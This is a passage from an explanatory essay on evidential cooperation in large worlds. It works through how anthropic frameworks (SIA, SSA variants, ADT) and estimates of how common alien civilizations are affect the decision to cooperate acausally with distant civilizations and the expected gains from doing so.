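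The difference can decide whether to cooperate. Suppose there are 100 players in the prisoner's dilemma, and two equally likely worlds. One contains 90 players of type A and 10 of type B, and the other contains 10 of type A and 90 of type B. If everyone cooperates, type A gains 10 × 2 − 90 = −70 in the first world and 90 × 2 − 10 = +170 in the second. A player of type A who uses SIA or wide-class SSA gives the first world a probability of 0.9, so she expects to lose 46 by cooperating. With narrow-class SSA she leaves the worlds equally likely and expects to gain 50. Knowing n has made SIA and wide-class SSA agree, but it hasn't made the framework irrelevant. (How the gains shrink as p(t′|t) falls depends on the shape of the utility functions.)

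The model also requires everyone to share a prior and to know that they share it. Civilizations that agreed on all the physics could still use different anthropic frameworks and so expect different gains from the same compromise. Treutlein considers his assumptions about common knowledge unrealistic and warns that dropping the common prior could reduce the gains further or break the analysis completely.

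### Alone or in a crowd

Real bargainers don't know n, and this can change their decision when some possible worlds have too few partners for cooperation to be worthwhile, or none at all. It would hardly matter if every possible world were populous and had the same proportions of types, because cooperation would then be worthwhile in all of them or in none.

Suppose there is a 1% prior probability that the universe contains 1,000 civilizations of our type and 1,000 of another. Otherwise, our civilization is the only one. Each civilization can cooperate, which removes 1 unit of the good that its own type values and adds 3 units of the good that the other type values. All civilizations make the same choice, and those of the same type make the same observations.

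If we are alone, cooperating wastes 1. In the crowded world, the 1,000 civilizations of our type give up 1,000 in total and the others provide 3,000, for a net gain of 2,000. That gain is worth 2,000 under total values, which sum our type's good, but only 2 under average values, which divide that sum by the number of civilizations of our type.

Each framework weights the crowded world against the lonely one by a different ratio. The ratio is 1 to 1 under narrow-class SSA, since both worlds contain someone like us, and 1/2 to 1 under wide-class SSA, since only half the civilizations in the crowded world are of our type. Under SIA it is 1,000 to 1. Applying these ratios to the prior odds of 1 to 99 gives the following results.

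| Framework | Probability of the crowded world | Value of cooperating, total values | Value of cooperating, average values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow-class SSA | 1% | +19.0 | −0.97 |
| Wide-class SSA | 0.5% | +9.1 | −0.98 |
| SIA | 91% | about +1,820 | +1.73 |

In the first row, cooperating is worth 0.01 × 2,000 − 0.99 × 1 = 19.01 for total values and 0.01 × 2 − 0.99 × 1 = −0.97 for average values. In the second row, the probability of the crowded world is 0.005/(0.005 + 0.99), or about 0.00503, so cooperating is worth 0.00503 × 2,000 − 0.995 for total values and 0.00503 × 2 − 0.995 for average values. In the third row, the probability is 10/(10 + 0.99), or about 0.910, which gives 0.910 × 2,000 − 0.090 for total values and 0.910 × 2 − 0.090 for average values.

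So a civilization with total values should cooperate under all three frameworks, although the calculated benefit differs between them by a factor of 200. A civilization with average values should cooperate only under SIA. Total values already weight the crowded world by its population, which is enough to outweigh its low probability. Average values don't add this weight, because they count a gain of 2 per civilization as 2 whether one civilization receives it or a thousand do.

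How far this result extends depends on the prior at which cooperating breaks even. For total values, that prior is 1 in 2,001 under narrow-class SSA, 1 in 1,001 under wide-class SSA and about 1 in 2 million under SIA. With a prior of 1 in 10,000, even total values would give different answers under different frameworks. Larger crowds make such disagreement less likely. With a billion civilizations of each type, a one-in-a-billion prior for the crowded world would be enough to favor cooperating under either form of SSA, though only barely under the wide-class form.

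For average values, the break-even prior is 1/3 under narrow-class SSA and 1/2 under wide-class SSA, and no increase in the size of the crowd lowers either figure. Under SIA it is 1 in 2,001, the same as for total values under narrow-class SSA, because in each case the size of the crowd enters the calculation once. Someone who already considers a crowded universe more likely than not will cooperate on average values too, whichever framework she uses. (Total values combined with SIA count the crowd twice, which is part of the dispute over whether a follower of EDT may use SIA.)

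The result for total values is also robust partly because the correlation is perfect. Suppose instead that one civilization's cooperating raises the chance that each other civilization cooperates by only one percentage point. In the crowded world, it then loses 1 itself and about 10 through others of its type, and gains 30 from the other type, for a net gain of about 19. The expected value is now −0.80 under narrow-class SSA, −0.90 under wide-class SSA and +17.2 under SIA, so the decision depends on the framework, as it did in the donation game with an unknown number of players. With a hundred times as many civilizations, all three expected values would be positive again. A civilization with total values can therefore ignore the choice of framework if the number of correlated partners in the crowded world is large compared with the odds against that world.

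### The evidentialist's wager

All these calculations assume EDT. Under CDT, cooperating in the same example loses 1 and gains nothing for one's own values, however many civilizations there are. MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Evidentialist's Wager* that an altruist who is unsure which theory is right should usually follow EDT, even if she thinks CDT is much more probable. They say she should hedge, as one might between uncertain moral theories, by giving more weight to the theory under which more is at stake. Correlated agents raise the stakes only under EDT.

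The number of civilizations therefore matters again. With N civilizations of each type and perfect correlation, cooperating is worth 3N − N = 2N under EDT and −1 under CDT. Someone with 5% credence in EDT who hedges by maximizing expected value should cooperate if 0.05 × 2N exceeds 0.95 × 1, or N > 9.5, so ten civilizations of each type are enough. N doesn't cancel because the loss under CDT is only their own and doesn't grow with the population.

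If N is uncertain, whether the wager succeeds depends partly on the anthropic framework. In the alone-or-crowded example with total values, cooperating under EDT is worth 19.0 with narrow-class SSA, 9.1 with wide-class SSA and about 1,820 with SIA. Under CDT, it loses 1 in either world. To cooperate, an agent therefore needs at least 5.0% credence in EDT under narrow-class SSA, 9.9% under wide-class SSA and about 0.055% under SIA. An agent with 7% credence would cooperate under narrow-class SSA but refuse under wide-class SSA, although she would cooperate under both if she were certain of EDT.

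The original paper uses a version of Newcomb's problem with lives at stake. A visible box contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease, and a closed box contains ten doses if a 99% reliable predictor expected the chooser to take only that box. Taking both boxes is better by one life under CDT, while taking only the closed box is better by 8.8 lives under EDT. A chooser with 1% credence in EDT should take one box only if correlated agents multiply the evidential stakes by at least 11.25. If her choice raises each such agent's chance of making the same choice by one percentage point, MacAskill and colleagues calculate that 1,025 of them would be enough.

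They can find that many without distant civilizations, citing Bostrom's estimate that Earth alone could sustain 10^16 future lives of normal length. Someone who accepts the doomsday argument will expect far fewer. In Neal's example, where the total number of humans who ever live is either 10^11 or 10^14, SSA reduces the expected number still to come from about 50 trillion to about 140 billion. But if even one in a hundred million of those people faced such a choice and had the required correlation with her, there would be about 1,400 of them. The wager comfortably survives this use of SSA because the doomsday argument lowers the probability of a large future only in proportion to its size.

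### Objections to comparing the stakes

The wager needs a common scale for EDT and CDT. Moral theories lack one, since nothing in a theory of duties specifies how bad a broken promise is compared with a death. MacAskill and colleagues think decision theories are easier to compare. EDT and CDT differ only in the probabilities they use to weight outcomes. Neither specifies what to value, so an altruist can apply the same values under both.

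One objection is that this scale is biased towards EDT. Suppose we compared total and average utilitarianism by stipulating that they agree about the stakes in a world with one person. In a world with n people, an extra unit of welfare for everyone would then matter n times as much on the total view, so the total view would nearly always outweigh the average view. Stipulating that EDT and CDT agree when there are no correlations might favour EDT in the same way.

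MacAskill and colleagues reply with a case in which correlation lowers the stakes under EDT. A charitable chooser faces Newcomb's problem with $10,000 in the visible box and a possible $20,000 in the other. Her evil twin faces the same problem at half the scale, always chooses as she does, and gives his winnings to an organisation that undoes the charity's work. Taking both boxes is better by $10,000 under CDT, but taking one is better by only $4,800 under EDT, because the twin's winnings cancel half of the benefit. This shows that the scale doesn't always favour EDT. But they think such cases are rare once one counts the many people who may exist in the future, so in practice EDT will nearly always have the higher stakes. Someone who objected to that outcome therefore has no reason to withdraw the objection.

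Other agents might also be anti-correlated with the chooser, tending to take two boxes when she takes one. If they were as numerous as the correlated agents, their effects would cancel under EDT and the choice would depend on CDT. MacAskill and colleagues think an exact balance would be a striking coincidence. They add that if anti-correlated agents were in the majority, EDT would recommend taking both boxes, and the stakes would still be higher under EDT. But EDT uses the numbers the chooser expects, which may balance even if the true numbers don't. If she has no idea which group is larger, her choice is not evidence of a large benefit either way. MacAskill and colleagues break the tie by induction from the chooser's own case, since she has no particular reason to think herself unusual. Under narrow-class SSA, she can't make that kind of inference if the universe is so large that it would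 contain someone like her in any case.

Hedging is also controversial. MacAskill and colleagues defend it with a case in which the visible box is empty and the closed one may hold $1 million. Under CDT the two choices are equally good, and under EDT taking one box is better by $980,000, so it seems foolish to take both, even for someone with 90% credence in CDT. They also report an experiment in which people were more likely to take one box when the stakes were higher under EDT. These arguments give some support to considering both theories, but they don't establish that one should multiply stakes by credences, which the N > 9.5 result requires.

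Anyone unsure between EDT and CDT should presumably also be unsure how to combine them. One rival rule, My Favourite Theory, is to follow whichever theory one thinks most probable. Under that rule, someone with 95% credence in CDT refuses to cooperate whatever N is. She would need a third-order theory to choose between the rules, a fourth-order theory to choose between third-order theories, and so on. MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge this regress as a major challenge and assume that it has a solution. They also leave open what kind of "ought" requires hedging. Writers on moral uncertainty can say that it is rational to hedge between moral requirements, but EDT and CDT are themselves theories of what is rational.

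If expected value is the right way to hedge, the required credence in EDT in the example with perfect correlation is 1/(2N + 1), where N is the number of civilizations of each type. That is about 5% if N is ten and about one in two billion if N is a billion. Someone who thought EDT almost certainly mistaken could therefore still have to follow it because of her estimate of how many civilizations there are.

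## How many civilizations each framework predicts

Researchers estimate how common civilizations are from two facts: a civilization arose on Earth, and nobody has found a trace of any other. They call the second fact the Fermi observation, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked his colleagues in 1950, "Where are they?" The frameworks differ mainly in how much to infer from our own existence.

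### An estimate with no anthropic correction

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, infer nothing from it. They calculate the expected number of detectable civilizations in our galaxy with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, from the rate of star formation to the lifetime of a civilization. Earlier writers usually used a single best guess for each factor, and a toy example shows why this is misleading. Suppose the chance of a civilization at each star is the product of nine factors, each of which could be anything from 0 to 0.2. With the best guess of 0.1 for each, the product is one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should contain about 100 civilizations, and the chance that it contains none is 3.7 × 10^−44. But if we draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time, because a few low draws make the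 product tiny.

The real factors are far more uncertain than this, above all the rate at which life begins. Sandberg and colleagues give that rate a distribution with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The expected number of civilizations in the galaxy then has a mean of 27 million but a median of 0.32. They find a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. The Fermi observation raises these chances to 53% and 39% if it is only that a search of a thousand stars found nothing, and to 99.6% and 85% if it is that nobody has ever settled our part of the galaxy.

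Ignoring our own existence makes sense under SSA if the universe is so large that somebody like us would exist however rare life is. (Strictly, narrow-class SSA would then ignore the Fermi observation too, as it does other evidence in a universe that large.)

### Weighting by the number of copies

*Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* (Finnveden 2019) starts from a similar prior and adds the weight that SIA requires. Its simple introductory case uses the roughly 10^22 stars in the observable universe. If a civilization arose once per 10^10 stars, there would be a trillion of them, most older than ours, and at least one would almost certainly have colonized the Milky Way. The empty sky therefore rules this out. It doesn't rule out one civilization per 10^20 stars, which makes about 100 in the observable universe, or one per 10^30 stars, which probably makes us the only one.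 But in any very large region, the higher of these two densities produces 10^10 times as many copies of our civilization, so SIA favours it by ten billion to one.

The full calculation estimates f, the fraction of Earth-like planets that eventually produce a civilization capable of spreading between galaxies. This is the chance that life arises, times the chance that it becomes intelligent, times the chance that an intelligent civilization spreads. For the origin of life, Finnveden keeps the standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude but lowers the median to one origin per 10^100 planets. He wants to show that anthropic reasoning leads us to expect life to be common even if we start from a prior on which it is extremely rare.

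He then takes into account that nobody has reached our galaxy. If probes travel at 80% of the speed of light, there are about M = 1.74 × 10^16 planets from which a civilization could have reached us by now. The chance that none did is (1 − f)^M, or roughly e^(−fM). That is about 3 in 100 million if f is 10^−15, 84% if f is 10^−17, and practically 100% if f is 10^−20 or less. So the observation eliminates high values of f and leaves the low ones as they were.

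Finally, he multiplies by the number of copies of our civilization, which is proportional to the chance that life arises and becomes intelligent. For any given chance of spreading, the number of copies is proportional to f, so a value of f ten times lower gets a tenth of the weight. Because low values get so little weight and high values conflict with the empty sky, f is left with a narrow range. Its median is 3.9 × 10^−17 and its peak is about 5.6 × 10^−17.

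Where the prior is about equal for each order of magnitude of f, the combined weight is f × e^(−fM), which is greatest when f is 1/M, or 5.7 × 10^−17. The median is (ln 2)/M, or 4.0 × 10^−17. At the median, there is an even chance that somebody would have reached us already. SIA therefore predicts that civilizations are as common as they can be without making the empty sky surprising.

Finnveden next simulates how civilizations would spread between the Big Bang and the time when planet formation has almost ended. At the median value of f, probes from Earth would arrive first in 0.5% of the space they could reach. Averaged over all values of f, Earth's share is 5%, because Earth would get much more space at the lower values. If humanity stayed at home, other civilizations would eventually take 64% of Earth's share, and 36% would remain empty. (The post's summary gives these figures as around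 70% and 30%.) The 64% varies between roughly 50% and 80% under other assumptions about travel and planet formation. In a reply to a reader, Finnveden says he has little confidence in the exact distribution of f, but more confidence that others would occupy between 30% and 95% of the space in our absence.

He prefers anthropic decision theory (ADT), Armstrong's proposal to choose for all linked copies at once. ADT leads to the same decisions as SIA for someone with total values.

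### How many should be in view

*On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (Olson 2020) derives a formula for a similar result. In its model, expanding civilizations appear at random in space and spread in all directions at a speed v, expressed as a fraction of the speed of light. Let α be the rate at which they appear, and let s be a constant that accounts for all the places and times from which light could have reached us. On average, αs civilizations have started within that range, but only αsv³ of them could have reached us, because an expansion at speed v fills only v³ of the volume that light would. The chance that no civilization has reached our location is therefore e^(−αsv³).

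Olson spreads his prior evenly over the orders of magnitude of α, so its density is proportional to 1/α. SIA multiplies this by α, for the number of civilizations like ours that arise, and by e^(−αsv³), the chance that nobody has overrun them, where v is the expansion speed as a fraction of the speed of light. The α and the 1/α cancel, leaving a posterior density proportional to e^(−αsv³). If nobody has arrived, the chance that nobody is visible either is e^(−αs(1 − v³)), which averages to v³ over this posterior. The probability that at least one expanding civilization is visible is therefore 1 − v³. At half the speed of light, this probability is 87.5% and the expected number of visible civilizations is 7. At 80% of the speed of light, the probability is 48.8% and the expected number is about 0.95.

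"Visible" here means that the light has reached us, and astronomers have searched only a small part of that volume. If they surveyed the whole sky and found nothing, the estimate of α would fall, but believers in SIA would still expect expanding civilizations to fill most of the universe eventually. Olson's formula gives an eventual share of about 95% if they expand at half the speed of light and 99% if they expand at 80% of the speed of light.

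The constant s and the limits of the prior drop out of the formula. SIA narrows the uncertainty about α to around three orders of magnitude, however wide the prior is. Olson sees this as a possible reason for scepticism, since it means the result depends almost entirely on SIA, which he calls the weakest part of his argument.

### Estimates under SSA

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, also conclude that expanding civilizations are common, but for a different reason. They assume humanity's date is a representative draw from the dates at which such civilizations originate, which is SSA-style reasoning. Suppose evolution had to complete several hard steps, each normally taking much longer than a planet's lifetime. With n such steps, the chance of completing them all within a time T is proportional to T^n. If n is six,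 a planet habitable for ten times as long as Earth is a million times as likely to produce a civilization. Many stars will last far longer than the Sun, so most civilizations should arise in the distant future, and we seem to be surprisingly early.

Hanson and colleagues argue that we seem early because expanding civilizations will soon fill the universe and prevent any more from arising in the space they hold. Later civilizations therefore never exist, and we are not unusually early among those that do. Fitting their model to the evidence, they find that expanding civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe and that we could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

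Tristan Cook's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, a report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, applies several anthropic approaches to one such model. Cook uses three priors, which differ in how easily civilizations arise. The middle prior gives about even odds that fewer than one civilization arises, on average, in a volume the size of the observable universe. He then updates on when we appeared, how long Earth remains habitable, and the fact that we see no expanding civilization. The table gives the resulting credence that we are alone in the observable universe.

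| Approach | Optimistic prior | Middle prior | Pessimistic prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| ADT, total values | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| SSA, all observers | 68% | 89% | 95% |
| SSA, only civilizations that have not expanded | 64% | 85% | 92% |
| ADT, average values | 70% | 89% | 94% |

(The ADT figures are not probabilities. They are the weight that a decision-maker should give to being alone, after allowing for how much her choices matter in each case.)

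The choice of framework matters far more here than the choice of prior. The SSA rows also contradict Hanson and colleagues, because we could be typical even if no civilization expands. If planets around long-lived stars cannot support advanced life, far fewer civilizations arise in the distant future, which makes our date less unusual. Cook's prior allows for this possibility, and SSA then strongly favours it.

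Cook also suspects an inconsistency in the original argument. Hanson and colleagues estimate the number of hard steps by comparing Earth with planets that are habitable for about as long, but then compare us with all advanced civilizations to argue that we are early. If one uses the wider comparison throughout, SSA counts heavily against the combination of many hard steps and long-lived planets, because that combination would make us very atypical.

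Cook's result depends on beliefs about long-lived stars. If every prior is spread evenly and some planets are sure to stay habitable for at least 30 billion years, the SSA credence that we are alone falls to 59%. It falls to 40% if one assumes only that we are not inside another civilization's territory, rather than that none is in view. In another test, Cook starts with a 0.3% chance that no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years. SSA raises this to 55%, only because we would be less typical if some planets stayed habitable for longer. An astronomer might find this as presumptuous as anything SIA implies about the number of observers.

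### Civilizations that never expand

The empty sky limits only the number of civilizations that expand, so SIA can still favour a universe with many civilizations that do not. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (Olson and Ord 2021) calculates how strongly. Let γ be the rate at which civilizations at our stage appear and q the fraction that go on to expand, so that expanding civilizations appear at the rate γq. If the prior for γ is uniform over orders of magnitude, the SIA weight is proportional to e^(−γqsv³), and integrating over γ gives 1/(qv³), up to a constant. The SIA update therefore divides the prior for q by q and the prior for v by v³.

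Suppose you think q, the fraction of civilizations that expand, is equally likely to be one in ten or one in a thousand. Under SIA, the odds become 100 to 1 in favour of one in a thousand, because the universe could then contain 100 times as many civilizations like ours before they overran each other. If you think expansion speeds of 0.1 and 0.9 of the speed of light are equally likely, SIA makes the slower one 729 times as probable. A low q is bad news for humanity, because q is also our own chance of expanding. It implies a late filter, something that stops civilizations at this point, which might be extinction, a loss of interest or the difficulty of travel. Cook credits Katja Grace with describing this consequence of SIA in 2010. If humanity does get past the filter, our estimate of q should rise again.

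If civilizations never expand, the limit disappears. Every extra civilization then adds to the number in our position, so SIA favours the highest density the prior allows.

*Presumptuous Philosopher Proves Panspermia* applies this reasoning to the idea that life can travel between stars. A universe where this happens might have a billion times as many civilizations, so we probably live in one, even if life rarely begins from scratch. The galaxy should then contain many living planets, which makes the Fermi observation harder to explain. But SIA counts only civilizations that see an empty sky. If even a few of our neighbours expanded, they would overrun the rest, so panspermia multiplies the number of such civilizations by the full billion only if almost none expand, which again favours a late filter.

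A late filter would give a bargainer many partners who each control very little. Hanson and colleagues estimate that an expanding civilization will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, whereas one that stays at home has a single planetary system. Finnveden argues that the number of civilizations and the size of each roughly cancel for someone with total values. Suppose that a region contains either ten civilizations like ours with a billion stars each, or ten billion with one star each. A policy that they all follow affects ten billion stars in both cases. If she counts her copies once, she should give the two cases the same weight as she would without any anthropic reasoning. (If she uses SIA and also counts correlated choices, as EDT does, she counts the copies twice and favours the crowded case by a billion to one.)

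The cancellation is only approximate. If one star in a million ever has a civilization, civilizations that stay at their home stars will use only a millionth of the stars that expanding ones could fill.

Cook's simulations show how much difference it makes to consider resources. In the simulated world that best fits the evidence under SIA, only about 2.5% of civilizations expand, and Earth's civilization would expect to control about 0.1% of the space it could otherwise reach. Someone with total values would bet on a different world because her choices matter so much there. In that world, about 90% of civilizations expand, and Earth's would control 31% of its reachable space. So a late filter can be probable under SIA even if someone with total values should plan for a different case.

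It also doesn't obviously change the terms of a bargain. If it stops everyone, our contribution shrinks along with everyone else's, so what we give up stays in proportion to what we gain.

### From our region to distant partners

All these estimates concern our galaxy, the observable universe or the part of it that Earth could reach. ECL partners can be much further away. If civilizations arise only once per 10^30 stars, we are almost certainly alone in the observable universe. But if the whole universe is 10^20 times as large, it still contains about a trillion civilizations. Sandberg and colleagues' 38% is therefore not the probability that we have no partners. Once there are many partners, their exact number hardly affects whether to cooperate, because it nearly cancels out when we compare cooperating with not cooperating.

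If the universe were no larger than the part we can see, the disagreement between frameworks would determine whether some values favor cooperating. In the earlier example with a lonely world and a crowded one, cooperating lost 1 if we were alone and gained 2 under average values if we were not. If we use Cook's credence that we are not alone as the probability of the crowded world, cooperating is worth about +2 under SIA. Under SSA with all observers and the middle prior, that credence is only 11%, so cooperating is worth about −0.67.

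The prospect of trade can also affect whether someone should act as though other civilizations exist. Cook adds a simple model in which expanding civilizations trade within the region that each can physically affect, which for us is about 4.5% of the observable universe by volume. Without trade, someone with average values would act as though she were alone. If she expects to gain much more from trades than she gives up, she should act as though others exist, because her choices then influence their resources as well as her own. Cook doesn't model partners outside that region, but he notes that an agent who rejects CDT might gain from trading with them too.

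Density also matters to a distant bargain because it bears on what share of civilizations resemble ours. In a comment on Finnveden's post, Stuart Armstrong, who devised ADT, compares two hypotheses. In the first, life always arises on planets almost exactly like Earth and never anywhere else, while in the second, it has a one-half chance of arising on any planet. SIA favours the first by two to one, because that hypothesis puts a civilization on every planet like ours instead of on half of them. ADT with total values favours the second, because it counts all agents who reason as we do, even if they evolved in other circumstances.

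Suppose a region has 1,000 planets, ten of them like Earth. If every Earth-like planet has a civilization and no other planet does, there are ten civilizations. If every planet has a 50% chance of having one, there are about 500, of which about five are on Earth-like planets. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, a bargainer from an Earth-like planet who uses SIA will think the first twice as likely as the second, because it predicts twice as many civilizations on planets like hers. She has nine potential partners under the first hypothesis, all from Earth-like planets, and about 500 under the second, nearly all from other kinds of planets.

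## What one's own values reveal about the values of others

A bargainer has to estimate what other civilizations want, but she can directly examine only her own civilization's values. Under SIA and wide-class SSA, having those values is evidence that they are common, because SIA gives more probability to worlds with many observers like her, and wide-class SSA to worlds where such observers are a large share of the total. This makes compromise less attractive. Someone who values art has no need to trade with other art lovers, who will make art anyway, so the larger she expects their share to be, the fewer partners she expects to find who could offer her anything new.

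### A bargain that both sides refuse

Consider two equally likely worlds. One contains 100 civilizations of type A and 10 of type B, and the other contains 10 of type A and 100 of type B. A civilization that cooperates gives up 1 unit of what its own type values and provides 3 units of what the other type values. Everyone has total values, and all choices are perfectly correlated.

If everyone cooperates in the world where A is common, type A gives up 100 and receives 30, a net loss of 70. In the other world, it gives up 10 and receives 300, a net gain of 290. Before any civilization learns its type, cooperating is therefore worth (−70 + 290)/2 = 110 to type A and, by symmetry, the same to type B.

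Now a civilization learns that it is of type A. Under SIA, the odds become 10 to 1 in favour of the world where A is common. Wide-class SSA gives the same odds, since both worlds contain 110 civilizations. Cooperating is now worth (10 × −70 + 290)/11, or about −37.3. A civilization of type B does the same calculation with the worlds swapped and gets the same result. An EDT agent of either type therefore refuses a bargain that both would have welcomed beforehand. (Whether such an agent should update in this way is disputed, and an updateless agent would keep to the policy worth +110.)

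In either world, the common type is right to refuse, because accepting would lose it 70. The rare type would gain 290 by accepting, but it also refuses because it assigns a probability of 10/11 to being the common type. Under narrow-class SSA, both worlds remain equally likely, so everyone accepts.

Treutlein's condition for gains from compromise gives the same answer. In a larger universe with the same proportions, a civilization of type A has a 10/11 chance of being in the world where 10/11 of the others share its type, and a 1/11 chance of being in the one where 1/11 do. So the probability that another civilization is also type A, p(A|A), is (10/11)² + (1/11)², or about 0.835, and the probability that it is type B, p(B|A), is about 0.165. (With only 110 civilizations, excluding the one doing the calculation changes these to 0.833 and 0.167.) Compromise requires 3 × p(B|A) to be at least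 p(A|A), but 3 × p(B|A) is only about 0.50.

Cooperating could still be worthwhile after the update if each unit given up provided enough to others. If the common type is R times as numerous as the rare one, the smallest return that makes cooperating worthwhile rises from 1 before the update to (R² + 1)/(2R) after it. That is 1.25 if R is 2, about 5 if R is 10, and about 50 if R is 100. A return of 3 is enough as long as R is below about 5.8. In Oesterheld's example, a person who cares only about suffering could provide 100 units to others for each unit she gave up. Cooperating would remain worthwhile after the update as long as R was below about 200.

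The refusal also depends on total values. Under average values, cooperating changes the amount per type-A civilization by −0.7 in the world where A is common and by +29 in the other world, so after the same update, a type-A civilization still expects to gain 2 from cooperating.

### How disagreement shrinks the gains

A civilization that rejects a fixed bargain might accept a smaller one. Treutlein models this with two types that each divide their resources between their own values and the other type's, and settle on the Nash bargaining solution. He finds that "different beliefs can put a tax on trade".

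In the earlier example of a common type and a rare one, the benefit grew as the square root of the resources spent, and everyone agreed that the common type made up three quarters of players. The common type gained about 23% over acting alone, and the rare type about 55%. The rare type expected a lot of help from its many partners, so it could accept terms that also suited the common type. If each type instead believes that its own members make up three quarters of players, both gain only 5.4%, because each thinks its partners are rare and won't give up much for them.

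The table shows how much each type gains over acting alone, calculated from Treutlein's formulas. In the two-world example, the 16.5% row matches the beliefs under SIA or wide-class SSA, and the 50% row matches those under narrow-class SSA.

| Probability that another player has the other type | Square-root returns | Logarithmic returns, 100 units of resources | Logarithmic returns, a billion units |
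|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 70% | 93% |
| 25% | 5.4% | 17% | 30% |
| 16.5% | 1.9% | 8.1% | 17% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 3.3% | 9.4% |

With square-root returns, the gains fall roughly with the square of the probability that another player has the other type. Let p be the probability that another player has one's own type. Each type then spends a share (1 − p)²/(p² + (1 − p)²) of its resources on the other's values. That share is half if both types are thought equally common, a tenth if the other type has a probability of 25%, and under 4% if it has 16.5%. As the probability falls, each player therefore expects fewer partners and less from each. Stuart Armstrong had earlier described this effect in acausal trade as a "double decrease". It occurs whatever has lowered the probability, so the anthropic framework affects the probability a player starts with but not how the gains depend on it.

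Logarithmic returns largely remove the second decrease. Each type now spends a share 1 − p on the other, so its contribution drops from half its resources to about a sixth when the other type's probability falls from 50% to 16.5%. But with a billion units to spend, that cut reduces the benefit per partner by only about 5%, because the first units produce most of the benefit. Treutlein relates this to what Eric Drexler calls "Paretotopia", where cooperating at all matters far more to everyone than getting a larger share.

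These differences are large compared with what ECL's supporters expect from it. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* (2024), a set of replies to objections by Nguyen and Aldred, reports an estimate that Oesterheld gave in conversation. He thinks acting on ECL is about as good for his values as multiplying his resources, and those of correlated agents who share his values, by 1.5 to 5. In the two-type model with square-root returns, compromise is equivalent to doubling one's resources if the types seem equally common, but to adding only 4% if the other type has a probability of 16.5%. To reach even the bottom of Oesterheld's range, a player would have to give the other type a probability of at least 41%. (More types with different values could raise the gains.)

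### Which civilizations to count

SIA and wide-class SSA gave the same result in the two-world example because both worlds had the same population. If the world where A is common also contains 990 civilizations that care only about their own planets and so take no part in the bargain, the result under SIA doesn't change. Cooperating is still worth −37.3 to each type.

Under SSA, the result depends on whether the reference class includes civilizations that neither side of the bargain could ever help. If the class includes only potential bargainers, nothing changes. If it includes all civilizations, one side changes its mind. Type A then makes up 100 of 1,100 civilizations in one world and 10 of 110 in the other, which is one in eleven in both. A civilization of type A therefore learns nothing from its type about which world it is in, and values cooperation at +110. Type B makes up 10 of 1,100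 in the first world and 100 of 110 in the second, so a civilization of type B is 100 to 1 confident that its type is the common one, and values cooperation at about −66.

If the reference class contains only civilizations with one's own values, there is no update, because every member has those values in every world. In this example, that is the same as narrow-class SSA. But in a sufficiently large universe, someone who narrows the class to her exact observations can learn no more from her biology textbooks than from her telescope.

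### Evidence from evolution and culture

How much a civilization should learn from its own values depends on how unsure it was beforehand about how common they are. Let x be the share of civilizations that have its values, and let its prior for x have mean m and variance v. If the total number of civilizations is known, SIA and wide-class SSA both multiply the probability of each x by x, which raises the expected share from m to m + v/m. In the two-world example, m is 0.5 and v is about 0.167, so the expected share rises to 0.835. If every share between 0 and 1 is initially equally likely, v is 1/12 and the expected share rises only to two thirds. At that share, the bargain with a return of 3 is worth accepting. If each civilization's values came from an independent toss of a coin known to be fair, one civilization's values would be no evidence about the rest.

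Evidence that narrows the range of plausible shares therefore weakens the anthropic update. If the example included a third world with 55 civilizations of each type, and both types gave that world a prior probability of just over a quarter, cooperating would become worthwhile for both.

Suppose both types discover something that is ten times as likely in the world where B is common. Type A returns to even odds and is willing to cooperate, but type B becomes more reluctant. For both to be willing, each would need its own evidence of the other. The anthropic update in this example is as strong as a single observation, so a type A civilization would return to even odds if it received a reliable report of just one independently evolved type B civilization, and so would a type B civilization that learned of an A.

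Nobody has a report of other agents' values, so the evidence has to come from theories about how values arise. Oesterheld suggests starting with human values and asking which of them biological and cultural evolution would tend to produce elsewhere. Values are probably common if natural selection favours them in almost any intelligent social species, and rare if they depend on an accident of Earth's history. Surveys of humans are weaker evidence than their sample sizes suggest, because everyone alive shares one evolutionary history. Oesterheld also warns that most of our partners might be artificial intelligences or evolved agents very different from us.

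Oesterheld thinks that some findings about human psychology may generalize to other civilizations. In a series of experiments, Bain and colleagues asked participants to imagine society in 2050 after some change, such as the legalization of marijuana or a large increase in the number of atheists. Participants tended to support a policy if they thought it would make future people more caring and moral. Their expectations about crime, poverty and economic development had less influence, or mattered only for some policies. If other civilizations think about distant places as we think about the distant future, they may care more about how kind our descendants are than how rich they are. Oesterheld treats these results only as an illustration, partly because the researchers did not ask about overall welfare, and partly because a devout Jain and a devout Salafist would disagree about what counts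 as kind.

How accurate such guesses must be depends on how values are distributed. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that human values are fragile. For example, a future that respected all of them except our dislike of boredom might repeat one pleasant experience forever. If the values of civilizations form small, isolated clusters, someone who slightly misjudges her partners' values may benefit nobody. But if they fill a continuous region, she only benefits somewhat different partners, which is just as good for ECL. Oesterheld points out that the gaps between human moral traditions are partly accidental. The Bible could have prescribed a fast during Ramadan, and in a large enough universe some version of it does.

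In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* (MSR is the older abbreviation for ECL), Lukas Gloor doubts that people could calculate a detailed compromise. Potential partners differ in how common their values are, how widely known those values are, and how easy they are to benefit. Gloor thinks these differences make ECL messy but not impossible, and he recommends simple rules of thumb. One is to help other value systems considerably when this requires little sacrifice, and to avoid harming them for small gains. This rule is also fairly robust to the anthropic update, because it selects trades with high returns.

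For a value as general as concern for the welfare of others, a good theory of how social species evolve could easily outweigh the update from a single observation of one's own values. There may be no such theory for an unusual value. Someone who cares mainly about an obscure kind of beauty has little evidence that others share this value except that she holds it herself, so her expected gains depend more heavily on the anthropic framework she uses.

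### Whether choices correlate across values

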